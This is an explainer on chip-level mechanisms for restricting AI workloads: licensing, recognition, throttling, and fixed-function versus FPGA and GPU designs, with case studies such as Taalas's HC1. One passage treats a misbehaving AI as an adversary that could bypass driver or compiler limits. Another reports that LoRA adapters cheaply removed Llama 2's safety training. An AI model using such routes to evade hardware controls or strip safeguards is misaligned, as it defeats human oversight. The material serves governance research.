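# Hardware mechanisms for restricting which AI workloads a chip can run

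## What does it mean for a chip to restrict AI workloads?

Most artificial intelligence runs on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells for data centres. A GPU normally runs any program its owner gives it. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed chips that would block some workloads or slow them down. A workload is a program together with its data and the scale at which it runs. Training a language model on 1,000 chips and answering a single question with the finished model are different workloads, even though they share most of their arithmetic.

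These proposals are one type of hardware-enabled mechanism, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function embedded in AI hardware to serve policy goals. Other types only report information, such as how much computation a chip has done. Some hardware-enabled mechanisms could be added to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's operation.

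### The arithmetic of a model

A chip handles a language model as a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, while inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce output. Both consist mainly of matrix multiplication. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Chip datasheets list FLOP/s, while laws tend to set thresholds in total FLOP. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

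A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, which take up 33.6 megabytes at two bytes each. To process one token (a word or part of a word), the chip multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, for a total of 33.6 million FLOP. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 accelerator lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes that half the weights are zeros the chip can skip. An ordinary matrix runs at half that rate, about 990 trillion FLOP/s, so the arithmetic takes 0.034 microseconds. The H100's memory bandwidth, the speed at which data move between its main memory and the rest of the chip, is 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights takes 10 microseconds, roughly 300 times as long as the arithmetic.

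If the chip processes 4,096 tokens together instead of one, arithmetic takes longer than memory traffic. The arithmetic time grows 4,096-fold, to about 139 microseconds, while the memory time only triples, to 30 microseconds. Training and reading a long prompt resemble this case, while writing an answer token by token for one user resembles the single-token case. Limits on arithmetic and limits on memory therefore affect different workloads.

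Large training runs also depend on interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a single H100 about 320 years at full speed, so developers divide the work among many chips. O'Gara and colleagues put frontier runs at more than 100,000 such chips. During training, the chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full set of updates, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. The H100's fastest links carry 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and would send that set in about a third of a second. At 1 gigabyte per second, a limit that has come up in US discussions of export rules, sending it would take more than two minutes.

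### From code to circuit

In a model's code, a matrix multiplication is a single line. For that line, a software framework such as PyTorch picks a kernel, a small program for the accelerator, or has a compiler generate one. The compiler translates the kernel into the chip's instructions. A good kernel splits the multiplication into tiles, which are blocks of the result. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) uses tiles of 128 by 128 values and adds up 32 terms of each value per step. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices this way takes 1,024 tiles of 128 steps each.

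The driver, a program on the host computer, then hands the kernel to the accelerator. The chip's firmware has already started the chip and set its clock and power. Scheduling circuits spread the tiles across the chip's many cores. Each core copies its part of the two matrices from main memory, through the L2 cache that all the cores share, into a small memory beside its arithmetic circuits. Those circuits multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. The results go back to main memory by the same path, or out over the interconnect if another chip needs them.

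A limit could act almost anywhere along this route, but limits are easier to bypass in some places than in others. The framework, compiler and driver all sit on the owner's computer, so the owner can replace them with versions that lack any limit placed there. Firmware is harder to replace. According to Ansari, NVIDIA fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip verifies its firmware's signature at start-up. A small protected part that holds keys and checks signatures for the rest of the chip is called a root of trust. In the hardware itself, a designer can reduce the bandwidth to memory, place a gate in front of essential circuits, or leave circuits out.

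A limit set deeper in the hardware is harder to remove, but there is less evidence at that level of what the program is for. By the time numbers reach the arithmetic circuits, nothing marks them as part of a language model, and climate simulations use the same multiplications.

### Four kinds of limit

A chip may lack the circuits that a workload needs. The designer chooses the circuits before manufacture, and a software update cannot add more. How many workloads this rules out depends on the type of chip. A fixed-function chip can carry out only one set task, a GPU executes whatever instructions it receives, and an FPGA has logic that the owner can rewire after purchase.

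Other chips would have all the circuits but run at full speed only with an operating licence, a signed digital permission that expires. In the simplest version, the check doesn't depend on the program, so a chip with a valid licence can train a model or forecast the weather.

Recognition, by contrast, depends on the program. The chip, or a secure processor beside it, looks for signs of a forbidden workload and refuses to continue if it finds them. The evidence for this so far comes from monitoring. Ansari cites classifiers that used power draw, network traffic, and core and memory activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. These results came from cooperative data centres, where nobody was disguising their workloads, and Ansari found no systematic test against users who do.

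Throttling, the last of the four, lets every program run but slows some or all of them. Ma and Forzani simulated a GPU whose caches shrink or respond late on command, and certain AI computations lost up to 80% of their speed when a resource was cut to an eighth of its normal level. Capping the bandwidth of the interconnect slows only work that spans many chips and leaves a single chip at full speed, so it restricts scale without having to identify the program. The cap becomes less effective as training methods need less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

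Designs can combine these. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a chip that uses up its licence as it computes and slows down or turns off when the licence runs out. In this design, the test is whether the chip has permission to run, and throttling is one of the penalties.

All four differ from a limit on who may buy or use a chip. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the United States has announced that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil will need export licences for advanced chips from 19 November 2026. The same rules cover data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. An export licence controls where a chip may go, but the chip can run any workload once it arrives. Location reports do not restrict workloads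 either. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company now requires some cloud companies outside the United States to verify where their NVIDIA chips are. However, when NVIDIA introduced its tracking service, it confirmed that the service had no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

### Purposes and adversaries

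People want these limits for several reasons, and each reason involves a different opponent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) follows computer security convention in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company that wants to avoid a regulation.

That company is the likely opponent if the aim is to stop large training runs that no regulator has approved. It owns its chips lawfully, has a reputation and contracts to protect, and will probably stop when evading the restriction would hurt it more than complying. Ansari expects such users to look for flaws in software and firmware or to reshape their workloads, and thinks signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks are an adequate defense in principle.

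Export enforcement has to deal with smugglers. CNAS describes one who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Whoever ends up with such chips has plenty of time to open them. Ansari thinks selective physical attacks are realistic for well-resourced groups outside government, and warns that the protections on current accelerators were designed for customers who share a cloud. To help enforce export controls, the US Commerce Department asked in October 2023 for proposals for hardware features that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models", and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some controls.

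A treaty between states raises the standard for tamper resistance again, because a government can own laboratories that alter individual chips on its own territory. Ansari argues that such attacks do not scale to thousands of chips, and that the graver danger is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run. Ansari therefore does not require an unbreakable chip, only that tampering leave evidence inspectors can later find, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. This is persuasive only where inspectors have access. CNAS attaches the same condition and sees full tamper-proofing as the way to reduce the need for inspections.

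The last purpose is to slow an AI system that has begun to misbehave. Ma and Forzani treat the system as the adversary and assume that it can run code on the host computer, rewrite its own kernels and interact with the operating system, but cannot change the circuits. It could therefore bypass a limit in the driver or compiler, but not one built into the memory hardware without software controls. The operator wants the model to run at full speed until something goes wrong, so the limit cannot be permanent. It has to take effect while the chip is running, and it needs a trustworthy signal to trigger it. Ma and Forzani leave the detection of misbehaviour to other research. They also consider a human adversary with physical access but assume that this person cannot alter the chip, so they do not address tampering, the main problem in the treaty case.

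### How far the field has got

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the most systematic account of what exists. It sorts 20 mechanisms by function (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates the readiness of each on a four-level scale. Some appear at more than one level because their variants differ in readiness.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls, refusal of service by cloud companies |
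| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by software, chip registries, limits on cluster size through external equipment |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | On-chip FLOP counting, hardware off-switches, remote disablement, licensing that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | On-chip limits on networking, approval of training runs by several parties' cryptographic keys |

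Every enforcement measure at the top level acts on people and companies. Governments restrict sales and demand reports, and cloud firms close accounts. Enforcement inside the chip appears only in the two lowest levels. Remote disablement appears in both because Ansari considers the technology an engineering task but its political prospects speculative, as few states would accept chips that a foreign power can switch off.

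The ratings are one author's reading of published work, made without a panel of experts, and Ansari concedes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along in private. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. CNAS sounded more hopeful in January 2024, when it found that much of the necessary functionality was already in wide use and that early operating licences could reach exported chips through a firmware update. The two judgements conflict less than they appear to, because Ansari was rating complete mechanisms while CNAS was counting components, such as signature checks and protected keys. CNAS also said that these components needed hardening before anyone could rely on them against a determined opponent. The throttling design from Ma and Forzani came out three months after the survey and has so far run only in a simulator, so by Ansari's definitions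 it would still require R&D.

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips. Ansari cites the same report as allowing another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough to matter, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. Chips already in data centres would keep working during that time, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a significant share of the world's computing power would be outside any such control.

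## How do fixed-function, reconfigurable and general-purpose chips differ?

Leaving a circuit out of a chip limits the owner only if the owner cannot replace it. On a general-purpose processor, new software can often do the missing circuit's job. The owner of a reconfigurable chip can build the circuit out of spare logic, whereas the owner of a fixed-function chip would have to order a different chip. These differences also largely determine what each type costs and how much electricity it uses.

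### Chips that follow instructions

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of a laptop or server, keeps its program in memory as a list of instructions. It fetches an instruction, decodes it to select the circuits it needs, reads the input numbers from registers (tiny memories beside the arithmetic circuits), carries out the operation and stores the result. Multiplying two numbers from memory and adding the product to a running sum takes several instructions. Some load the numbers, one or two do the arithmetic, and the rest keep count and jump back to repeat the steps for the next pair. The same circuits run every program, so changing what a CPU does only requires changing its instructions.

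A GPU also follows instructions, but each one does more work. On NVIDIA's chips, an ordinary instruction applies to 32 sets of numbers at once. The chips also have matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. A single tensor-core instruction can multiply a 16 by 16 matrix by a 16 by 8 matrix, which takes 2,048 multiplications.

Matrix units are less flexible than the rest of the GPU because they handle only the number formats that the designer built in, and the formats in use keep changing. *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models moved from 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's A100 in 2020 to 8-bit ones in 2022, and that in 2023 the industry standardised a family of formats that includes MXFP4. In MXFP4, each weight takes four bits and shares a scaling factor with 31 others. Developers now release models in this format, and older GPUs can run them even though they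 have no circuits for it. On the A40, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, a kernel keeps the weights in 4-bit form in memory and converts them to 16-bit numbers just before the matrix units multiply them.

### Chips that the owner can rewire

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory without a fixed function. Its basic element is the lookup table, a small memory that stores an output for every combination of inputs. A table with six inputs holds 64 bits. If the only bit set to 1 is the one for the case where all inputs are 1, the table behaves as an AND gate. With other contents, it can compute any other function of six inputs. Flip-flops next to the tables each hold one bit from one clock tick to the next, and a dense grid of wires and switches connects everything.

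A multiplier built from lookup tables takes up a lot of room, so manufacturers add hard blocks, which are ready-made circuits for common jobs. Some hard blocks are memories, and others, called DSP (digital signal processing) blocks or slices, do arithmetic. Each slice in AMD's UltraScale chips computes (A + D) × B + C, using a multiplier that takes one 27-bit and one 18-bit number. The Alveo U55C, the AMD board that Yang and colleagues used, has about 1.3 million lookup tables and 9,000 DSP slices.

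The bitstream is the file that configures an FPGA as a particular circuit. It fills the lookup tables, sets the switches and selects the modes of the hard blocks. To produce one, engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog. Software then translates the description into lookup tables and flip-flops, assigns each a place on the chip and routes the connections between them. This can take hours for a large design, but loading the finished file normally takes seconds.

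In this way, Yang and colleagues gave the U55C a circuit for MXFP4. The circuit multiplies 4-bit weights directly by 16-bit activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs), so it needs no conversion step. The FPGA can also become a CPU and run ordinary software if the owner loads a bitstream that describes one.

FPGAs stay useful for a long time because they can be reprogrammed. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* that manufacturers often keep an FPGA model in production for five to 25 years, and that most FPGAs on sale are made with older processes of 16 to 28 nanometres. The most advanced chips of mid-2025 used 3 nanometres.

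### ASIC does not mean fixed-function

A chip factory transfers circuits onto silicon through masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer. On a fixed-function chip, that pattern determines the task. Its arithmetic circuits are wired directly to one another, with no instructions to fetch and no switches in between. Bitcoin-mining chips, for example, compute a single cryptographic function. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic describes a more extreme case from the start-up Taalas, a chip with a single language model wired into it. Making a chip with a different function requires new masks and a new production run.

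An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one application, but it can still be programmable if that application is broad. Many writers nonetheless use "ASIC" to mean a fixed-function chip. The Atlantic Council puts ASICs at the rigid end of its scale, as chips that "can perform only the specific operations for which they were designed". That description is accurate for a Bitcoin miner but misleading for a neural network chip, whose specific operations may be matrix multiplications and other steps that a program can combine in any order.

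Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC of this broader sort. Google designed it for neural networks, but it reads instructions and runs many different models. In *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021), Google's engineers treat it as a programmable machine throughout. They conclude that compiler compatibility matters more than binary compatibility, meaning that a new TPU should accept the same source code as the old one but need not run programs compiled for the old one. This question could not arise on a fixed-function chip, which has no programs to compile. They also recommend letting several users share a chip, and note that advances in neural networks change the workload over time. A later paper on the fourth-generation TPU (Jouppi and co-authors, 2023) documents how rapidly Google's mix of models had changed since 2016.

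Some of the most powerful AI chips are ASICs that can run more than one task, so a rule that treated all ASICs as locked to one task would miss them. For a workload limit, the relevant property is whether the chip accepts new instructions.

### Where the energy goes

Arithmetic is a small part of a chip's electricity use. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives typical figures of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an operation on 16-bit floating-point numbers, 0.6 for moving a single bit across a chip, and about 5 for reading a bit from DRAM, the usual type of main memory. Fetching a 16-bit weight from DRAM therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much energy as about 530 of these operations.

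For the matrix of 16.8 million weights in the previous section, fetching the weights takes about 1.3 millijoules, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.005 millijoules. If the chip processes 4,096 tokens together, main memory access takes about 4 millijoules and arithmetic takes about 21, not counting data movement within the chip. Batching changes the energy balance, as it does the time balance, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it thousands of times.

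Handling instructions is the other large use of energy. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania estimate that a processor instruction uses about 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic in it, a register read twice as much and a read from on-board memory ten times as much. These are rough teaching figures, but they agree with Google's experience. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), by the lead author of Google's TPU papers, explains that control logic, on-chip memory and register access account for most of the energy a CPU uses in matrix multiplication. An 8-bit addition took only 0.03 picojoules on the 45-nanometre chips in use when engineers first compiled such figures.

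Google's TPU reduces memory reads and control logic by using a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multiplying circuits. Each circuit multiplies, adds, and passes its numbers to its neighbours on the next clock cycle. An input value that enters at one edge passes through 256 circuits, so the chip reads it from memory once and uses it 256 times. A simple signal travelling with the data replaces complex control logic. Jouppi estimates that the design reuses data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. The TPU can remain programmable because one instruction can start so many operations that the overhead of fetching and decoding it is negligible.

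*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) shows that memory access sets a minimum energy per operation, which limits how much specialisation can save. Accelerators therefore gain most when they can leave main memory idle. Suppose an operation uses 0.15 picojoules, handling its instructions uses 15 (the lecture's ratio), and fetching the weight it needs uses 80. Eliminating instructions entirely would save only about a sixth of the total. Generating an answer token by token for one user is close to this case. When a chip processes many tokens together, removing instruction handling saves a much larger share of the energy.

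An FPGA fetches no instructions unless its owner configures a processor on it. Its overhead comes instead from the switches and wires that every signal has to cross.

### What rewiring costs

In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) implemented a set of circuit designs twice, on an Altera Stratix II FPGA and as ASICs. Both versions used 90-nanometre technology, so the comparison isolated the effect of reconfigurability. They then divided the FPGA's silicon area, delay and dynamic power (the power used to switch signals) by the ASIC's. Delay is the time a signal takes to get through the slowest path in the circuit, which sets the maximum clock speed.

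| What the FPGA version used | Area | Delay, fastest FPGA grade | Delay, slowest FPGA grade | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35× | 3.4× | 4.6× | 14× |
| The same plus DSP blocks | 25× | 3.5× | 4.6× | 12× |
| The same plus memory blocks | 33× | 3.5× | 4.8× | 14× |
| The same plus both | 18× | 3.0× | 4.1× | 7.1× |

The area ratio of 35 is an average over designs whose ratios ranged from 17 to 54. As a check, Kuon and Rose modelled a different commercial FPGA and found that lookup tables and flip-flops filled only 3.4% of the area of a logic cluster and its surrounding routing. Nearly all the rest made the connections programmable. An ASIC needs only the 3.4%, which implies that an FPGA takes up about 29 times as much area.

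Hard blocks narrow the area gap because a ready-made multiplier on an FPGA is much the same circuit as a multiplier on an ASIC. Kuon and Rose estimated that the gap would fall to about 4.7 times if a design fully used every hard block on the Stratix II. Hard blocks barely improved speed, because signals still had to travel through the programmable wiring to reach them, and some designs became slower.

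These ratios are historical and may not hold for current AI chips. The test circuits were small, the comparison left out the chip's external connections, and two foundries made the silicon. Kuon and Rose could not draw a conclusion about static power, the leakage that continues when nothing switches, because their ratio was 87 under typical conditions but 5.4 in the worst case. Kuon and Rose also designed their ASICs with standard libraries of logic gates. They cite earlier findings that hand-drawn circuits run three to eight times faster than such designs, which would widen the gap.

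Hard blocks still matter on FPGAs. When Yang and colleagues moved the multipliers of their arithmetic unit out of the DSP slices and into lookup tables, the unit needed 59% more tables. They also rebuilt a published ASIC design that saves area by looking up partial products instead of using multipliers. It took 3.6 times as many lookup tables as their own unit on the FPGA, where multipliers are already built in and lookup tables are scarce.

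### Language models on FPGAs and GPUs

For AI, the FPGA's closer competitor is the GPU, which can do far more arithmetic. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the specifications of AMD's V80 FPGA with those of NVIDIA's A100 GPU, which uses the same 7-nanometre class of process. The A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 25 times the V80's 25 trillion. Its memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high, at 2 terabytes per second against 819 gigabytes.

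FPGAs should therefore do badly at processing a prompt, when arithmetic is the bottleneck, and much better at generating the answer. *HyCoInfer* (2026) cites an example, an FPGA accelerator called FlightLLM running the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on an AMD U280 board. FlightLLM took 21.5 milliseconds per output token, about as long as an A100, but it took nearly 30 times as long as the A100 to produce the first token, which requires processing the prompt.

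Three recent comparisons measured energy as well. Each handled one request at a time, which suits FPGAs best.

| Comparison | Model and number format | Power | Speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: U55C FPGA and A40 GPU | Six models of 1 to 20 billion weights; MXFP4 weights on both chips | FPGA 67 W on Llama 3.1 8B; GPU on average 4.7 times the FPGA's | GPU 2.7 times faster | GPU uses 1.75 times as much |
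| He and colleagues: V80 FPGA and A100 GPU | Qwen 3 1.7B; table lookups on the FPGA, 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers on the GPU | Peak of 190 W and 300 W | FPGA 1.1 to 1.5 times faster | GPU uses 3 to 6 times as much |
| *SymbolicLight V2*: FPGA and RTX 5090 GPU | Its own energy-saving model; integers on the FPGA, 32-bit numbers on the GPU | About 28 W and 164 W | FPGA 1.6 times faster | GPU uses 9 times as much |

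The largest ratio, from *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), is the least reliable. It compares the same trained model on a GPU and an FPGA, but the GPU used 32-bit numbers while the FPGA used integers, which are simpler to compute with. The two devices' power sensors were also not calibrated against each other, and the GPU setting was the fastest on record for that model but not the most energy-efficient.

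The best-matched comparison is by Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for HyperAccel, a company in Seoul. Both chips read the same number of bytes per token, and the GPU ran a kernel that other engineers had tuned for such work. The table gives averages for a context (the text the model has to take into account) of 512 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the GPU's speed advantage grew to 4.2 times and its energy disadvantage shrank to 1.18 times. In one case, the smallest Llama at the longest context, the GPU used less energy than the FPGA. The measurements covered only the time spent generating answers and left out the power used by the host computers.

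He and colleagues dealt with the shortage of arithmetic differently, by replacing most multiplications with table lookups. They grouped activations into pairs and replaced each pair with the nearest of 64 typical pairs, and did the same for weights with 16 typical pairs. That leaves 1,024 possible products for each group of weights, which they calculated in advance and stored as tables in the board's main memory. The FPGA loads the tables onto the chip as it needs them and does only a quarter of the arithmetic. The approximation lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 33.1 to 30.8. The FPGA's advantage also shrinks as models get larger. He and colleagues calculate that with a 32-billion-weight model it would reach only 0.8 times the speed of an A100 that uses 4-bit weights. One of them has a financial interest in AMD, which makes the V80.

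Better software can also reverse these rankings. He and colleagues found that optimised kernels and compressed weights made Llama 2 7B run 2.38 times faster and 3.27 times more energy-efficiently on an A100. With those changes, the GPU was 2 to 6.37 times faster than earlier FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency. The V80 FPGA's results against the A40 and A100, which both date from 2020, also do not apply to newer chips such as the H100, which has about four times the V80's memory bandwidth.

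Sharing a chip among many users favours the GPU, because processing requests together makes arithmetic the bottleneck again. Training is limited by arithmetic for the same reason, so FPGAs are at a disadvantage there too. Some engineers therefore combine the two and give the FPGA only the steps that depend on memory, such as searching stored text. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that this cut energy use by a factor of 1.07 to 4.66, depending on the method.

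Comparable evidence on ASICs is scarcer and comes mostly from their makers. Google Cloud reports that its Ironwood TPU is 3.7 times better than the earlier TPU v5p in carbon emissions per operation, but this compares only two Google chips. Taalas claims that its hard-wired model uses a tenth of the power of current systems.

### When a custom chip pays for itself

A company that needs a fixed function has to decide whether to buy FPGAs or to pay for the design of its own chip. Let *D* be the one-off design cost, *F* the price of an FPGA and *A* the cost of making one ASIC. Then *n* FPGAs cost *F* × *n*, and the same number of ASICs cost *D* + *A* × *n*. The two are equal at

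N = D / (F − A)

If the ASIC design costs $20 million, each FPGA $1,500 and each ASIC $200, the break-even volume *N* is 20,000,000 / 1,300, or about 15,400 chips. The ASIC is cheaper only above that volume. According to the Atlantic Council, companies use FPGAs for research and early versions of a product, and may switch to an ASIC or a CPU once sales grow.

The three values are illustrative, and real ones vary widely. Bajic reports that Taalas spent $30 million on its first product. *SpeedLLM* (2025) gives prices of about $8,000 for an AMD U280 FPGA board and $17,000 for an A100. These prices are for complete boards with memory, so a comparable ASIC price would also have to include a board. If the finished ASIC board cost $6,000 less than the FPGA board, 5,000 units would recover a design cost of $30 million.

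Electricity savings lower the break-even point. If the ASIC does the same work with 50 watts less, it saves 1,752 kilowatt-hours over four years of continuous use, worth $175 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding that to the $1,300 difference in the first example lowers *N* from 15,400 to about 13,600. A saving of 500 watts, which might apply to a large accelerator, lowers *N* to about 6,600.

The risk that the algorithm changes works in the other direction. Let *p* be the probability that a change makes the chips useless during their working life, so that the company has to design and buy a second set. The expected cost of the ASICs is then (1 + *p*) × (*D* + *A* × *n*), while the owner of the FPGAs loads a new bitstream. The break-even point becomes

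N = (1 + p) × D / (F − (1 + p) × A)

At *p* = 0.5, the original example gives 25,000 chips. If a change is certain, it gives about 36,400. The formula somewhat understates the cost of FPGAs because it leaves out engineering the new bitstream.

This probability is not small in AI. Language models changed number formats twice between 2020 and 2023, and Jouppi and colleagues observed that neural networks were growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year. A programmable ASIC reduces the risk because new software can accommodate many of the changes. Google's TPUs are programmable ASICs, so in practice the choice is seldom between an FPGA and a completely rigid chip.

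### Who can change a chip's function

| Type | One-off design cost to the user | Unit cost | Energy per task | How and how fast its function changes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | None beyond software | Varies widely | Highest for matrix work | New instructions, at once | Anyone who can run code on it |
| GPU | None beyond software | About $17,000 for an A100 | Low when it processes many tokens together | New instructions, at once | Anyone who can run code on it |
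| Programmable ASIC, such as a TPU | High for the company that designs it | Low in large numbers | Low for matrix work | New instructions, at once | Anyone who can run code on it |
| FPGA | Engineering of the bitstream | About $8,000 for a U280 board | Can be below a GPU's for one user at a time; well above an ASIC's | New bitstream: seconds to load, much longer to design | Whoever controls the bitstream and has hardware engineers |
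| Fixed-function chip | $20 million in the example | $200 in the example | Lowest, for its one task | New masks and a new production run: months | The designer, together with a chip factory |

The last column matters most for workload limits, because adaptability makes them harder to enforce. If customers want to run next year's models, the manufacturer has to let them load functions it did not foresee. Customers can then also load functions that a regulator has forbidden, unless something else on the chip checks them.

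The arrival of MXFP4 illustrates this, although nobody was trying to block the format. The A40, a GPU, had no circuits for MXFP4 and ran it through conversion, which made it somewhat slower. The U55C, an FPGA, also had no such circuits until a configuration file added them. Taalas had built its first chips around its own 3-bit format, and Bajic says the second generation will support the standard 4-bit formats.

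When a chip lacks a specialized circuit, the loss of speed depends on what else the chip contains. The matrix units of an A100 reach 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while its ordinary 32-bit circuits reach 19.5 trillion. If NVIDIA had left the matrix units out, the chip could still train a model at about a sixteenth of the peak speed. The owner could compensate by buying more chips or waiting longer, so leaving such a circuit out of a general-purpose processor makes a workload slower or more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

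On an FPGA, the obstacle is expertise. *Beyond the GPU* (2025) notes that programming one is known to be difficult and to require specialised hardware knowledge. This would stop many ordinary users, but chip companies and governments have engineers with that knowledge, and once one team has written a bitstream, others with the same board may be able to load it.

Fixed-function chips enforce a limit on workloads most reliably, but they expose their owners to the risk that the algorithm will change. In the example above, an even chance of such a change raised the break-even point from 15,400 chips to 25,000. A government that required these chips would impose that risk on buyers, who would have a reason to prefer hardware they can adapt.

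## Can a chip be built to run only one model, or to run models but never train them?

The start-up Taalas wired a language model into a chip, which left it extremely exposed to changes in algorithms. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. Two other companies have advertised looser limits. Etched announced a chip in 2024 for a single family of models, and OpenAI's Jalapeño, unveiled in June 2026, is for running language models but not training them. Only the HC1's limit is clearly one that new software cannot remove.

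### One model, fixed in the wiring

An ordinary accelerator keeps a model's weights in memory and fetches them for each calculation. In Taalas's HC1, the weights are part of the circuit, so the design needs no separate memory chips. Changing the model requires new metal layers, the wiring that a factory adds on top of the transistors. Bajic, who runs the company, says it can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months. Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared, and Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspected a long lead time. Some of that delay may have come from developing the first chip.

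Wiring the weights into the chip removes the main delay in generating an answer for one user, which is fetching the weights from memory. At two bytes each, the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to fetch them for each token, which limits it to about 210 tokens per second. Taalas claims 17,000 for the HC1. Reporters saw nearly that speed when they tried a public chatbot that Taalas hosts. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives almost 16,000, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) gives 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions. heise online found no independent benchmarks. Bajic's announcement gives power use only as a ratio, a tenth of what existing systems use.

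Taalas says the chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors, made in a 6-nanometre process. If these figures are right, the weights cannot be in ordinary rewritable memory. SRAM, the usual memory inside a chip, needs six transistors per bit, so 8 billion three-bit weights would take 144 billion transistors, nearly three times as many as the HC1 has. Taalas compressed the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers to fit them in, which Bajic concedes made the model somewhat worse than it is on a GPU.

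The owner can still set the length of the context and load low-rank adapters (LoRAs). A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without altering the original ones. Where the model computes XW, with X the input and W the fixed weights, the adapted model computes

XW + XAB

A is a tall, narrow matrix and B is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and A has 16 columns, then A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. A chip can therefore keep W in its wiring and put A and B in a small rewritable memory.

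Small adapters can greatly change a model's behaviour. In 2023, Lermen and co-authors used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, including the 70-billion-weight version, on a single GPU for less than $200. Bajic does not say how large an adapter the HC1 accepts, but any useful size would allow similar changes. The wiring fixes the model's size and most of its knowledge, but an adapter can still change its tone and how readily it refuses requests.

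Hard-wiring a leading model would take many chips. The HC1 is close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece, and it holds 8 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, each with different wiring. Bajic says the second-generation platform, HC2, is considerably denser. He planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in the spring and a frontier model on HC2 by the winter of 2026.

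AMD has since bought Taalas. It announced a definitive agreement on 6 August (AMD, 2026) and, according to the German market report *AMD-Aktie* (2026), gave notice of completion on 17 November. AMD has not named a price, but a Russian report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), puts it at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD's August announcement mentions neither of the planned chips and gives no product date, so a successor to the HC1 remains a plan.

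### One family of models

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that use a calculation called attention to relate each token to the others. Etched, a start-up in San Jose, announced a chip called Sohu that would run transformers and nothing else. It listed the models that Sohu could not run:

- the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements
- AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins
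- Stable Diffusion 2, an older image generator
- convolutional and recurrent networks, two designs that were common before transformers

Etched added that its chips would be useless if state-space models, a rival design for handling text, replaced transformers.

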